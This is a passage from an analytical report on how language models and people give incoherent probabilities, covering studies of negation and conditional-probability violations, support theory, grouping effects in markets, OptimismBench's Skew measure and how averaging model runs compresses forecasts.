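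Paleka and colleagues tested models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-mini, by asking them related questions separately. They used ten checks, two sets of base questions, and 5,000 groups of related questions for most models. Even with the tolerance of 0.01, o1-mini failed the negation check in 58% of cases for questions from forecasting platforms and 52% for questions generated from news articles. It did better on the check that compares an event with its logical consequence, failing in 27% and 18% of cases respectively.

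They then compared each forecaster's inconsistency with its Brier score. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

| What they correlated with the Brier score | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of the negation rule | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Violations of the rule for conditional probabilities | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Violations of all ten rules | 0.62 | 0.49 |
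| Errors on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The most informative check was the rule for conditional probabilities, which requires the chance of A, multiplied by the chance of B given A, to equal the chance of both. The negation check predicted accuracy on one set of questions, but its correlation with accuracy had the wrong sign on the other. The combined measure predicted accuracy only slightly better than the MMLU error rate did, so much of its correlation may arise because stronger models do better on most tests. An alternative measure, which counts how many standard deviations the answers are from what random sampling could produce, had higher correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. All these figures come from the few forecasters left after Paleka and colleagues excluded those less accurate than a constant forecast of 50%.

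Coherence alone does not make a forecast informative. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) gives the example of a system choosing among three labels. If it always assigns a probability of one-third to a label being correct and two-thirds to it being incorrect, it passes every coherence check, but its forecasts provide no information about the particular case. Training for accuracy can also improve coherence. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites 2025 work in which training a model on the outcomes of forecasting questions reduced its violations on the coherence tests of Paleka and colleagues.

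### Separate chats and a single dialogue

The answers about the Donbass come from a test with 30 scenarios, ten each for complements, nested events and equivalent descriptions. Filbry and colleagues took the base questions from ForecastBench and wrote the variants themselves. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and two open-weight models, Google's Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen2.5 32B. They asked each question first in a separate chat, and then in a dialogue that still contained the earlier questions and answers.

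When models answered related questions in separate chats, their answers violated the rule being tested more than 50% of the time for almost every combination of model and rule. Gemini gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 and an 88% chance that it would not, a total of 123%. It gave a 3% chance of at least 1,000 deaths in direct conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027. When the question asked whether the death toll would "reach four figures", it answered 10%, so someone who trusted that figure would pay more than three times as much for the same contract.

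Within a single dialogue, Gemini's violation rate fell to 10% (three of 30 scenarios), and Gemma broke a rule in only one scenario. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but lack a lasting representation shared across conversations.

The difference between the two settings is large enough to hold despite the small sample, but the rates themselves are imprecise. If a model breaks a rule in five of ten scenarios, the 95% interval runs from about 19% to 81%. For three violations in 30, it runs from 2% to 27%. The count also includes violations of any size. Gemini's answers of 50% for a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election and 55% for anyone else count as a violation, although V is only 0.0025, a quarter of the threshold that Paleka and colleagues use. Random variation between runs could also cause small violations. For nested events, each scenario contains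 six thresholds and counts as a violation if even one pair is in the wrong order.

Some of the questions do not match exactly either. One is whether Elon Musk will be removed as Tesla's chief executive before 2027, and its supposed negation is whether he will still hold the job on 1 January. If he resigned, both answers could be No, so a total below 100% would be reasonable. Another pair is about whether courts will "block" or "strike down" restrictions on postal ballots. A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so Qwen's answers of 70% for "block" and 60% for "strike down" could be consistent. Gemini's answers of 30% and 35% are inconsistent, because striking a rule down is one way to block it.

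The good results within one dialogue are also easier to achieve than they may appear, because a model that can see its earlier answer of 35% only has to subtract it from 100%. If the question about China not blockading Taiwan came first and received 88%, the same subtraction would give 12% for a blockade. Both pairs would add up to 100%, but the forecast for a blockade would be 35% or 12% depending on which question came first.

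Checking whether the probabilities of an event and its complement add up to 100% is a weak test for the error most relevant to longshots. In the earlier election example, one candidate has an 80% chance of winning and four have 5% each. A model that compresses each probability separately towards 50%, with a calibration slope of 1.34, would give the favourite 74% and each longshot 10%, a total of 114%. If the same model were asked only whether the favourite will win or lose, it would answer 74% and 26%, which total 100%, so the compression is visible only in the total for all five candidates. The excess could have other causes, including random variation in the answers, which can push totals above 100% when most of the outcomes are unlikely. Yuan and colleagues did find larger errors in totals over several outcomes than in complementary pairs.

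### Near-perfect totals in Prophet Arena

Yang and colleagues compared 21 models on the Prophet Arena events in which exactly one listed outcome can occur. Every model's probabilities summed to one between 99.3% and 99.6% of the time.

Yang and colleagues' procedure makes it much easier for a model to give probabilities that add up to 100% than answering in separate chats would. The model gives probabilities for all of an event's contracts together, and it can start from the market prices in its prompt, which arbitrage has already brought close to a total of 100%. Yang and colleagues also allow the total to deviate slightly from 100%, but they don't state by how much.

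The score is a poor guide to forecasting accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest score, 0.996, but also the worst Brier score of any model on the platform, 0.303. A second score measures the share of neighbouring pairs that a model puts in the right order when outcomes are nested, such as Bitcoin finishing above $200,000 or above $220,000. This score varied more, from 0.901 for Grok-3-Mini to 0.999 for GPT-5. Some models put about one pair in ten in the wrong order even though they could see the whole list.

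### Fifteen models on the same stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar searched for every possible Dutch book in a set of answers instead of checking one rule at a time. They showed 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a stock and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, which can be combined into 14 events. They asked each question in a separate session to imitate different users asking one model.

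They limit the arbitrageur to contracts with a total face value of one dollar and calculate the largest guaranteed profit. In one especially incoherent set of answers, a model gave 40.00% to a fall of up to one standard deviation, 38.33% to a rise of less than that, and 81.67% to either. The first two add up to 78.33%, so a trader who buys contracts on them and sells one on the third earns 3.34 cents on three dollars of contracts, or 1.11 cents per dollar. The smallest adjustment that makes the answers consistent is also 1.11 points per answer, raising the first two and lowering the third.

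The average guaranteed profit was 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, and 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. On average, at least one of Mistral's 14 answers would therefore have to change by about 20 percentage points to make them all coherent. Brier scores varied far less, from 0.197 to 0.216.

The more coherent models were usually more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Memorization could contribute to this result, because several models were trained on data from after the test period, and a model that had memorized the outcomes would be both accurate and coherent. The prompts did not name the stocks, which makes memorization a less likely explanation.

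Forecasts were less coherent when questions linked several events. When Andrews and Sarkar added questions about the joint movements of two stocks, the guaranteed profit rose by a further 0.24 cents per dollar. Adding questions can never reduce this profit, so they also compared sets of the same size, and the sets with more logical links were again less coherent.

### Two routes to the same probability

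Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested a less obvious constraint on seven recent models. A probability has to agree with the figures obtained by splitting the question into cases:

P(X) = P(Z) · P(X given Z) + P(not Z) · P(X given not Z).

In one item, a newspaper reports that a textile plant will not close. The newspaper's past record gives a 25.8% chance that it is careful. The chance of closure is 11.4% if it is careful and 37.4% if it is careless, so the overall chance is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 30.7%. Potash asked the model for each of these probabilities in a separate call, then compared its direct answer for the overall chance with the figure calculated from its other answers.

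The average gap ranged from 0.08 in log odds for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5. Claude Opus 5.5 had the second-smallest gap, at 0.12. The two smallest gaps correspond to less than 2 percentage points. Haiku's corresponds to about 9 points for an answer near 50%. Longer reasoning did not reduce the gap. The two most coherent models used 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek V4-Pro used 16,900 and had the third-smallest gap.

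Potash also asked some questions in three wordings to test whether the gaps were stable. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 both had an average gap of 0.26. GLM's gaps mostly changed direction with the wording, so averaging several answers should reduce them. Gemini's gaps mostly stayed the same across wordings, so averaging would not remove them.

A large gap between a model's direct and calculated answers was a useful warning of error. Within each model, the correlation between the size of the gap and the error in the direct answer was between 0.40 and 0.62. Where the gap exceeded 0.5, the average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as where it was at most 0.1. Part of this relationship is unavoidable, because two different answers to one question cannot both be right. However, the gap does not show which answer is more accurate. When the two differed widely, the calculated answer was closer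 to the truth in 64% of cases for Gemini but only 28% for Haiku.

Simple totals were close to 100% in this test, with a median deviation of at most 2 points for every model, even though each question went to a separate call. This seems to conflict with Filbry and colleagues' results, but they would have counted a 2-point deviation as a violation. The tasks also differ. Potash's prompts contain all the relevant evidence, and many of the questions have an answer that the model can calculate, so two separate calls can agree because both reach the correct figure. The answer to a question about Taiwan can't be calculated this way, so each call has to form its own estimate.

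### Why conflicts between chats persist

Yuan and colleagues point out that forecasting systems usually answer each question independently. One person can ask a model whether Taiwan will be blockaded and get 35%, while another asks the same model whether it will not be and gets 88%. The two answers add up to 123%, but neither looks odd alone, and the two people don't see each other's. On an exchange, a trader could sell both contracts at these prices and earn 23 cents on every pair, far more than the fee in the earlier example. Traders would keep selling both until the total was close to a dollar. Nobody earns anything by finding a conflict between separate model calls, and an answer in one chat has no effect on the next. The totals can therefore stay wrong by any amount until someone considers the questions together.

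## How wording and the list of options change a probability

Gemini's probabilities for a blockade of Taiwan and for no blockade added up to 123%. At least one of them was wrong, but the total doesn't show why. Wording can distort a probability in at least four ways, and checking for a total above 100% detects only some of them.

| Effect | Invented example | How it shows up |
|---|---|---|
| Unpacking: naming the parts of an event raises its probability | "An accident" gets 4%, but "a traffic accident, a drowning or any other accident" gets 6% | The detailed description gets more than the short one |
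| Grouping: the list of outcomes changes each outcome's share | A party gets 24% on a list of four parties, but 30% when the only alternative is "another party" | Each list totals 100%, but the lists disagree |
| A pull towards Yes: the outcome named in the question gets too much | 55% for passing an exam and 55% for not passing it | An event and its opposite total more than 100% |
| A tilt towards good outcomes | 60% for passing and 40% for not passing, when half the students pass | Only the actual results reveal it |

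### Naming the parts of an event

Psychologists first studied unpacking in people. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events instead of to the events themselves. Each description A has a support s(A), the strength of the evidence a person sees for it. If exactly one of A and B is true, the person's probability for A is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

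The theory also assumes that a description covering two cases, H₁ and H₂, has no more support than the cases have when people consider them one by one:

s(H) ≤ s(H₁ or H₂) ≤ s(H₁) + s(H₂).

Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997) point out in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment* that "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" describes the same event as "homicide" but can bring more evidence to mind. The longer description may remind people of a possibility they had overlooked, or make one they knew about more prominent.

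Under the same assumption, totals exceed 100% when people judge several outcomes one at a time. Suppose four outcomes have equal support, and people give "any of the other three" only half the support those three deserve. Each outcome then gets 1/(1 + 0.5 × 3) = 40%, for a total of 160%. Koehler and colleagues asked 115 people at Stanford how likely a student was to have each of four possible majors, based on one course the student had taken. They told participants that 35% for one major leaves 65% for the others, but only seven people gave totals of 100% or less. Evidence that supports every outcome should not change the total, but totals were higher for courses that fitted all four majors well, such as statistics, than for courses that fitted none, such as modern physics.

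Doctors make the same error. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) gave 52 physicians the case of a man with a heart attack. Each physician estimated the probability of one of four prognoses, from death in hospital to survival for more than ten years. The average estimates were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%.

Telling people that the probabilities must total 100% does not remove the effect. In another of Redelmeier and colleagues' experiments, 59 hospital doctors read about a woman with abdominal pain. One group gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other group's list also named appendicitis and two other conditions. Both groups knew their answers should add up to 100%. The first group gave "none of the above" 50%, while the second gave the three added conditions and "none of the above"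 a total of 69%. The average for gastroenteritis was 31% on the short list and 16% on the long one.

With only two outcomes, the formula for P(A, B) always gives a total of 100%, because the same two supports appear in both answers. Redelmeier and colleagues confirmed this with 149 medical students. Half judged the chance that the heart-attack patient would survive the hospital stay, and half judged the chance that he would die. The averages were 78% and 21%, a total of 99%. People therefore neglect alternatives that nobody has spelled out, rather than simply inflating whatever outcome a question names.

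### Shading towards equal shares

Grouping effects can arise even when someone sees the whole list and gives answers that add up. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that people's probabilities lean towards an equal share for every outcome listed. They suggest that people start from equal shares and adjust too little for what they know. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models such judgments as a mixture of support and a prior belief. For N listed outcomes, a simple version is

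stated probability = (1 − λ) · (share of the evidence) + λ/N,

where λ is the weight on equal shares.

The wording of a question can also imply a list of options that isn't printed. "Will Sunday be hotter than any other day next week?" suggests two possibilities, Sunday or not Sunday, so the starting point is 1/2. "Which day will be the hottest?" suggests seven, so the starting point is 1/7. Fox and Rottenstreich reported effects of this kind in 2003. *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) repeated four of their studies with 603 Americans and mostly replicated the results, but the effects were weaker.

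These mechanisms can all make longshots look too likely, but they affect favourites differently. The table shows their effects in an election where the evidence supports a probability of 80% for one candidate and 5% for each of four others, assuming that people discount unnamed alternatives by half or put a tenth of the weight on equal shares.

| Mechanism | Favourite | Each longshot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
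| No distortion | 80% | 5% | 100% |
| Neglect of unnamed alternatives | 88.9% | 9.5% | 127% |
| Shading towards equal shares | 74% | 6.5% | 100% |
| Compression towards 50% (slope 1.34) | 73.8% | 10% | 114% |

Neglect of alternatives raises the probabilities given to both the favourite and the longshots, so on its own it does not produce the favourite–longshot pattern. Dividing the answers by their total of 127% does produce it, giving the favourite 70%, which is too low, and each longshot 7.5%, which is too high. In a market, arbitrage could have a similar effect by bringing inflated prices back to a total of one dollar, although it would not necessarily lower them all by the same proportion.

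### Grouping effects in market prices

Arbitrage does not correct prices that are shaded towards equal shares, because those prices already total 100%. In *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field*, Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues (2013) tested whether grouping affects prices when people trade for money. They ran a laboratory market and a field experiment on basketball and World Cup football, changing the grouping while the underlying events stayed the same. They also examined existing markets, which included markets with well-informed traders at major financial institutions and nine years of horse races, according to Caltech's *Psychology Influences Markets*. Grouping affected prices in all four sources of data.

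In racing data covering 6.3 million starts between 1992 and 2001, bettors treated longshots as more likely to win in smaller fields. Shading probabilities towards equal shares would produce this pattern. If equal shares get a weight λ of 0.1, a horse to which the evidence gives 2% gets 3.8% in a field of five and 2.6% in a field of twelve. Small fields may differ from large ones in other ways, so the racing data are weaker evidence than the experiments.

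An exchange can therefore influence a price through its choice of contracts. Suppose the evidence supports a 30% probability that inflation will be above 3%. If "above 3%" is one of four ranges listed, the same formula gives it 29.5%. If the exchange splits it into three ranges, making six in total, those three add up to 32%. A trader could profit from the difference without risk only if both versions traded at the same time.

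Comparing Yes and No contracts at the same price can distinguish a pull towards Yes from a general overpricing of longshots. Suppose Yes contracts at 5 cents win 3% of the time, so buyers lose 40% on average before fees. If longshots are overpriced however the exchange words the question, No contracts at 5 cents also win 3% of the time, and their buyers lose the same amount. If traders overpay for Yes in particular, No contracts at 5 cents might win 7% of the time, and their buyers would gain 40%. An average over both sides would then show no bias.

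Kalshi has this kind of asymmetry in its contracts on individual people and companies, where Bartlett and O'Hara found that takers overpaid for Yes. Traders may like to bet that something will happen, or they may want the outcome that the exchange labelled Yes. Researchers cannot distinguish these motives from prices alone.

### What OptimismBench measures

Philipp Schoenegger and co-authors reported a lean towards Yes in 2024, in language models that are now several generations old. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) provides a larger and more recent set of data, although it is presented as a test of optimism. Cho and Koshiyama wrote 60 short scenarios, such as a student preparing for an exam, and asked 16 models from eight developers for the probability of success and, separately, of failure. They changed the wording between the two questions as little as possible, for example from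 "passes the exam" to "does not pass the exam". They asked each question five to ten times. They left out answers of exactly 50%, which changed no model's average by more than 1.3 points.

Their measure, which they call Skew, is

Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure)) = P(success) + P(failure) − 100.

Cho and Koshiyama call a positive Skew optimistic and a negative one pessimistic. Fourteen models had a positive Skew, from +4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. The other two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had Skews of −5.1 and −7.7.

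Skew is the excess of the total over 100%, and optimism need not change the total. Suppose a model starts from a t% probability of success, adds o points to good outcomes and takes o points from bad ones, and adds y points to whichever outcome the question names. Its answers are t + o + y and (100 − t) − o + y. They total 100 + 2y, so Skew is 2y and o cancels out. A model that gave every project a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of failure would have a Skew of zero. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-5.4 gives the student a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of failing. These total 92%, so the pair counts as pessimistic by 8 points, even though 20% is lower than the 28% chance of failure implied by the first answer.

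Cho and Koshiyama recognise part of this problem. They note that GPT-5.4-mini inflates both outcomes, and they publish the average answer to each question for six models. These averages make it possible to cancel the pull towards the named outcome, by averaging P(success) with 100 − P(failure):

| Model | Success | Failure | Total | Chance of success, both wordings averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
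| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3% | 55.8% | 113.1% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% | 55.5% | 109.7% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8% | 56.4% | 106.2% | 47% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8% | 51.2% | 105.0% | 51% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1% | 55.6% | 103.7% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4% | 48.9% | 92.3% | 47% |

The totals differ by 21 points, but the averaged chances of success differ by only about 5. Gemini Pro counts as optimistic and Claude Sonnet as pessimistic, yet Gemini Pro's averaged chance of success is slightly lower, at 46% compared with 51%. These models differ mostly in how much probability they give to whatever outcome the question names, and less in how likely they rate success. The scenarios are invented, so there are no outcomes to show which figure is more accurate.

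On this reading, OptimismBench is good evidence that most of the models are pulled towards the named outcome. They differ from people in this, since most of these models' totals were well above 100%, while the medical students' two answers totalled 99%, as support theory predicts. The comparison is loose, because the students judged one medical case and the models judged 60 everyday ones.

Several checks suggest that the totals are a stable property of each model. Changing "a person" to "you" or "your friend" moved the results by less than 2 points. In a comparison of 17 models in six languages, Skew varied more between models (a standard deviation of 7.2 points) than between languages for the same model (1.5 points). When a scenario stated the probability, as in "the acceptance rate is 25%", every model repeated it and Skew was zero, so the distortion appears only when the model has to form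 its own estimate.

Another experiment in the paper tested the effect of evidence more than wording. Adding one sentence, such as a note that a founder has ten years of experience, raised or lowered the estimates. The gap between the good and bad versions was about 20 points for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Claude Sonnet. A forecaster should adjust for a founder's experience, though perhaps not by that much.

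### Base models and chat models

To find out where the distortion comes from, Cho and Koshiyama compared eleven models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor (a base model) into an assistant (a chat model). The two versions of each model have the same architecture and earlier training, and they answered the same questions, so a difference between them should come from post-training. The totals below are 100 plus Skew.

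| Model | Total before post-training | Total after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 114.6% | 109.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 87.6% | 78.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100.4% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 116.1% | 102.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 116.1% | 99.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 66.3% | 107.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 93.6% | 118.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 101.9% | 121.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 96.9% | 112.2% |
| Gemma-2-2b | 82.5% | 136.0% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 108.0% | 105.2% |

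Post-training lowered the total probability in all five models from Alibaba's Qwen family and raised it in all four of Meta's Llama models. It does not reliably make answers more coherent, since the total moved closer to 100% in five pairs of base and post-trained models and further away in six. Cho and Koshiyama describe Qwen's post-training as compressing the bias, but Qwen3-4B's total fell from almost exactly 100% to 84.5%.

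The comparison shows that something in post-training matters but doesn't identify what. Cho and Koshiyama hypothesize that Llama's training rewards helpfulness while Qwen's gives more weight to truthfulness. Base models also often fail to answer in the required format. Only about 60% of answers from the two larger Llama base models and 11% from the Mistral base model were usable, so the "before" figures for these models describe a selected set of answers. The five Qwen pairs are also weaker evidence than five unrelated pairs would be, because models in one family share much of their training recipe.

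### Warnings in the prompt

Cho and Koshiyama tried to correct the bias in GPT-5.4 by warning it that AI systems overestimate good outcomes and underestimate bad ones. The mean estimate fell from 49.5% to 46.0%. They interpret this as removing about a third of the model's Skew of 10 points, but a mean estimate and a Skew are different quantities. The warning also addresses the wrong fault, because a model that followed it exactly would lower its probability of success and raise its probability of failure by the same amount, leaving the total at 110%.

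Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested warnings against real outcomes. They gave four models from 2024 a set of 100 ForecastBench questions that resolved in December of that year. A plain request for a percentage served as the control, and 37 other prompts each added one idea. Three of these warned about known biases: anchoring (staying too close to the first number considered), overconfidence, and a preference for round numbers. Selected results, with a negative change meaning better accuracy:

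| Addition to the prompt | Average distance from 50% | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 13.4 points | – |
| Warning about anchoring | 11.9 points | +0.001 |
| Warning about overconfidence | 13.7 points | 0.000 |
| Warning about round numbers | 14.1 points | +0.011 |
| Start from the base rate | 15.9 points | −0.011 |
| Count how many of 100 similar cases would occur | 15.2 points | −0.014 |
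| Use Bayesian reasoning | 19.9 points | +0.030 |
| Propose, evaluate and select an answer | 17.5 points | +0.033 |

None of the three warnings changed accuracy significantly. The one about overconfidence hardly changed the forecasts' average distance from 50%, so it did not make them more cautious. Only the last two prompts had a statistically clear effect in the main analysis, and both made forecasts worse. The two prompts about base rates and similar cases improved accuracy in a simpler analysis that treated every forecast as independent, but not in the main analysis, which allowed for differences between questions and models.

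The study could have missed a useful correction for longshots. The standard errors are about 0.0055, so the warning about anchoring or overconfidence could still have improved the score by 0.01. A warning that stopped models from giving 10% to events that happen 5% of the time would improve the score by only 0.0025, so it would have appeared to have no effect.

Schoenegger and colleagues then tried 18 longer prompts, including some from earlier forecasting research and some generated by Anthropic's and OpenAI's tools. They added OpenAI's o1 and o1-mini, which reason at length before answering. No prompt reliably improved accuracy, but the prompts did change the average forecast. It was 38.4% with a prompt that combined base rates with frequencies, and 50% with a prompt written by experienced forecasters that asks for odds under various conditions. Forecasts made with the second prompt were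 significantly less accurate than the control's. An apparent lean towards Yes can therefore depend on the prompt as well as on the model.

### Changed advice at a fixed probability

Much of the research on framing measures what a model recommends, and a recommendation can change while the probability stays the same. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* tests this case by stating the probability in the prompt. One version of the prompt gives a treatment, investment or lawsuit a 60% chance of success, and the other gives it a 40% chance of not succeeding. The model doesn't have to estimate the probability, so a difference between its answers comes from how it uses the number.

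Across seven models and 6,644 comparisons, the recommendation changed between "yes", "no" and "uncertain" in 32.4% of cases. The rate ranged from 21.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63.3% for the older GPT-4o-mini. Only 42 cases (0.63%) were reversals between yes and no. In the most common change, the model was uncertain when the prompt mentioned success and said no when it mentioned failure.

The models also rated the action as riskier when the prompt mentioned failure. The difference was 0.54 points on a five-point scale when success had a 20% chance, and 0.11 when it had an 80% chance. In a follow-up with three models, telling them to work out both probabilities and rely on them reduced the changes in advice by only a third. Stating both probabilities in the prompt reduced the changes far more.

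These results are weak evidence about forecasts, because a model could read both versions as a 60% chance and still give different advice. OptimismBench's models did repeat stated probabilities correctly. Wording also affects people's decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues gave medical students a case of fever and headache and mentioned either sinusitis alone or sinusitis with four more serious conditions. Of the students given the longer list, 32% recommended a brain scan, compared with 20% of those given the shorter one.

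Cho and Koshiyama's pilot with seven models shows that treating advice as a probability can be misleading. They asked how strongly the models would recommend an action and, separately, its alternative. GPT-5.4's two ratings totalled about 63 out of 100, although its probabilities for success and failure totalled 110. Two recommendations need not add up to 100, because a model may reasonably rate both options low. The difference between the totals therefore may not show a reversal from optimism to caution, which is how Cho and Koshiyama interpret it.

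### A direct test of unpacking and grouping in models

None of these experiments with language models tests unpacking or grouping directly. OptimismBench uses only two outcomes, and support theory predicts no distortion of the total in that case. Filbry and colleagues compared equivalent descriptions, but a synonym such as "reach four figures" does not name the parts of an event. Andrews and Sarkar came closest by asking models about ranges of stock returns both separately and in combination. In their Dutch book example, the probabilities of the two separate ranges added up to less than the probability of the combined range, the opposite of what unpacking would produce. One selected example does not show how models behave in general, and the guaranteed profit they report does not depend on whether the sum or the combined probability is larger.

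A suitable experiment could use numerical outcomes such as next month's inflation rate. Researchers would ask the same model, in separate chats and without market prices, for the probability of inflation above 3% in several ways:

- as a single event;
- as one event with its parts named, such as "3 to 3.5%, 3.5 to 4%, or above 4%";
- as three separate questions, whose answers the researchers add up;
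- as one range on a list of four, and as three ranges on a list of six.

If unpacking affects models, the second answer should be higher than the first, and the sum of the three separate answers should be higher still. If models lean towards giving every option an equal share, the two lists should give different probabilities even though each list totals 100%. Asking about the opposite of every event would measure how much models favour the outcome named in the question. Without this check, that bias could inflate the three separate answers and be mistaken for an effect of unpacking. Repeating each question unchanged would show how much of the difference is random.

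Like other tests of coherence, this one could be run before the outcomes are known, and it would need far fewer questions than a calibration test. If models give a tenth of the weight to an equal split among the options, the probabilities from the two lists should differ by 2.5 percentage points. If the differences vary from question to question with a standard deviation of 10 points, about 125 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect. We would still need the actual inflation figures to tell which version is closest to the truth.

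## Which causes of market bias can operate in a language model

Longshots may be overpriced because of preferences over money, trade among many people, or one person's judgment. Some of these causes require things that a model answering a question does not have. For example, love of risk requires a stake, and a bookmaker's protection against insiders requires customers.

### Preferences over money

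A language model stakes no money on its forecasts, so a preference for large payouts cannot explain why it answers 5% when the right figure is 2%. Impatient traders may leave a longshot overpriced because selling it would tie up their money for a year, but that cannot explain the model's error either.

An AI agent that trades must choose bets as well as judge probabilities, so preferences such as love of risk could matter. Suppose it pays 8 cents for a Yes contract that pays $1 if the event happens. If it puts the event's probability at 10%, the purchase follows from its forecast. If it puts the probability at 5%, it has accepted an average loss of 3 cents, and the cause must be how it chooses bets. Racetrack data record only the bets, but researchers can ask an agent for both its probability and its trade. Comparing the two is not conclusive, because an agent may state one probability and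 trade as if it held another. The simulated bets in Prophet Arena do not test for love of risk, because the researchers fixed the betting rule.

### Trade among many people, and averages of many runs

Many AI forecasting systems average several runs of a model. Disagreement among the runs does not by itself raise this average, whereas disagreement among traders can raise the market price of a longshot above their average belief. In Manski's model, beliefs spread evenly from 0% to 20% produce a price of 16.7 cents, because a dollar buys far more contracts on a longshot than against it. If 20 runs give forecasts spread evenly over the same range, their average is 10%. A user could bring the effect back by acting on the highest of the 20 forecasts, much as the most optimistic traders act on their own high estimates when they buy.

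Averaging forecasts adds up opinions when it should multiply the evidence behind them, and a racetrack betting pool does the same. When 55 of 100 bettors have clues that favour one horse, that horse gets 55% of the pool, although the clues together make it almost certain to win.

Suppose a fifth of all events of some kind happen, so the odds are 1 to 4. Two runs of a model each find a different clue that is right 75% of the time. A clue in favour multiplies the odds by three, and a clue against divides them by three. If the clues are independent once the outcome is given, the results are:

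| Clues | Forecasts of the two runs | Average | Probability given both clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both against | 7.7% and 7.7% | 7.7% | 2.7% |
| One each way | 42.9% and 7.7% | 25.3% | 20.0% |
| Both in favour | 42.9% and 42.9% | 42.9% | 69.2% |

Each run is calibrated, but the average of the runs is not. Events to which the average gives 7.7% happen only 2.7% of the time, so someone who paid 7.7 cents for such contracts would lose 65% of the stake on average. The average is too close to the base rate of 20%, so moving it away from 50% does not always correct it. In the last row, moving 42.9% away from 50% would make it worse. Alur and colleagues cite Baron et al. (2014) and Satopää et al. (2014) for making forecasts more extreme.

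This argument applies only if the runs have different evidence. The agents in Alur and colleagues' system choose their own searches, so their evidence probably differs in part. Averaging ten of these runs lowered the Brier score from 0.1182 to 0.1140. By contrast, Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B each of their stock questions five times, with the same data in every prompt, and 95% of the answers were identical across all five passes, so averaging those answers would not make the forecasts more moderate.

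Asking for several estimates in one answer does not create a crowd either, because the model writes each estimate with the earlier ones in its context, so they are not independent. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked models for five estimates, each with a weight. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol estimated the probability that a keen birdwatcher drove a long-haul truck and belonged to a birdwatching club. Its direct answer was 2%, and in a separate call its five estimates ranged from 0.5% to 5%, with a weighted mean of 1.925%. In a later experiment, asking for weights as well as estimates raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points on problems with a calculable answer.

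Researchers could measure how much averaging compresses forecasts by fitting the log-odds slope to single runs and then to averages of two, five and ten runs. If averaging causes the compression, the slope should be near 1 for single runs and rise as more runs are averaged.

### Two models of noisy judgment

Misjudging small chances is the explanation for market bias that applies most easily to language models, because it doesn't require money or other traders. Psychologists have two closely related models of how such errors arise.

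In *Surprisingly Rational* (2012), Fintan Costello and Paul Watts proposed that people follow probability theory but make random errors along the way. A person estimates a probability by recalling cases and counting how often the event happened. With probability d, the person misreads a case, counting a Yes as a No or a No as a Yes. If the event happened in a share P of the cases, the average estimate is

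E = (1 − d)P + d(1 − P) = (1 − 2d)P + d.

The model covers the probabilities of single events and of combinations such as "A and B", but not conditional probabilities.

The second model is the Bayesian sampler, which Jian-Qiao Zhu, Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater published in 2020. Here the person reads every case correctly but considers only N of them. Small samples mislead, so the person blends the sample with a prior expectation, as if β extra cases had ended in Yes and another β in No. The average estimate is

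E = (N·P + β)/(N + 2β).

The two formulas describe the same line when d = β/(N + 2β). For example, with eight cases and β = 1, d is 0.1 and both models give E = 0.8P + 0.1. A sampler with these settings never gives an individual answer below 10%, but a person who misreads cases can answer 0%, even though their average answer is at least 10%.

The pull towards 50% in Bürgi and colleagues' Kalshi model is the same line with d = 0.045.

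The noise leaves some totals intact and inflates others. With d = 0.1:

| Outcomes, each judged separately | True probabilities | Average answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 30% and 70% | 34% and 66% | 100% |
| Three, equally likely | 33.3% each | 36.7% each | 110% |
| Ten, equally likely | 10% each | 18% each | 180% |

With two outcomes, the noise raises one answer by as much as it lowers the other. With ten equally likely outcomes, every probability is below 50%, so the noise raises them all. In general, the average total for n outcomes is 1 + (n − 2)d. If d is 0.1, the ten answers average 18% each, and anyone who paid 18 cents for each 10% chance of winning $1 would lose 44% on average. The same noise can therefore make longshots overrated and make the probabilities of a full set of outcomes add up to more than 100%.

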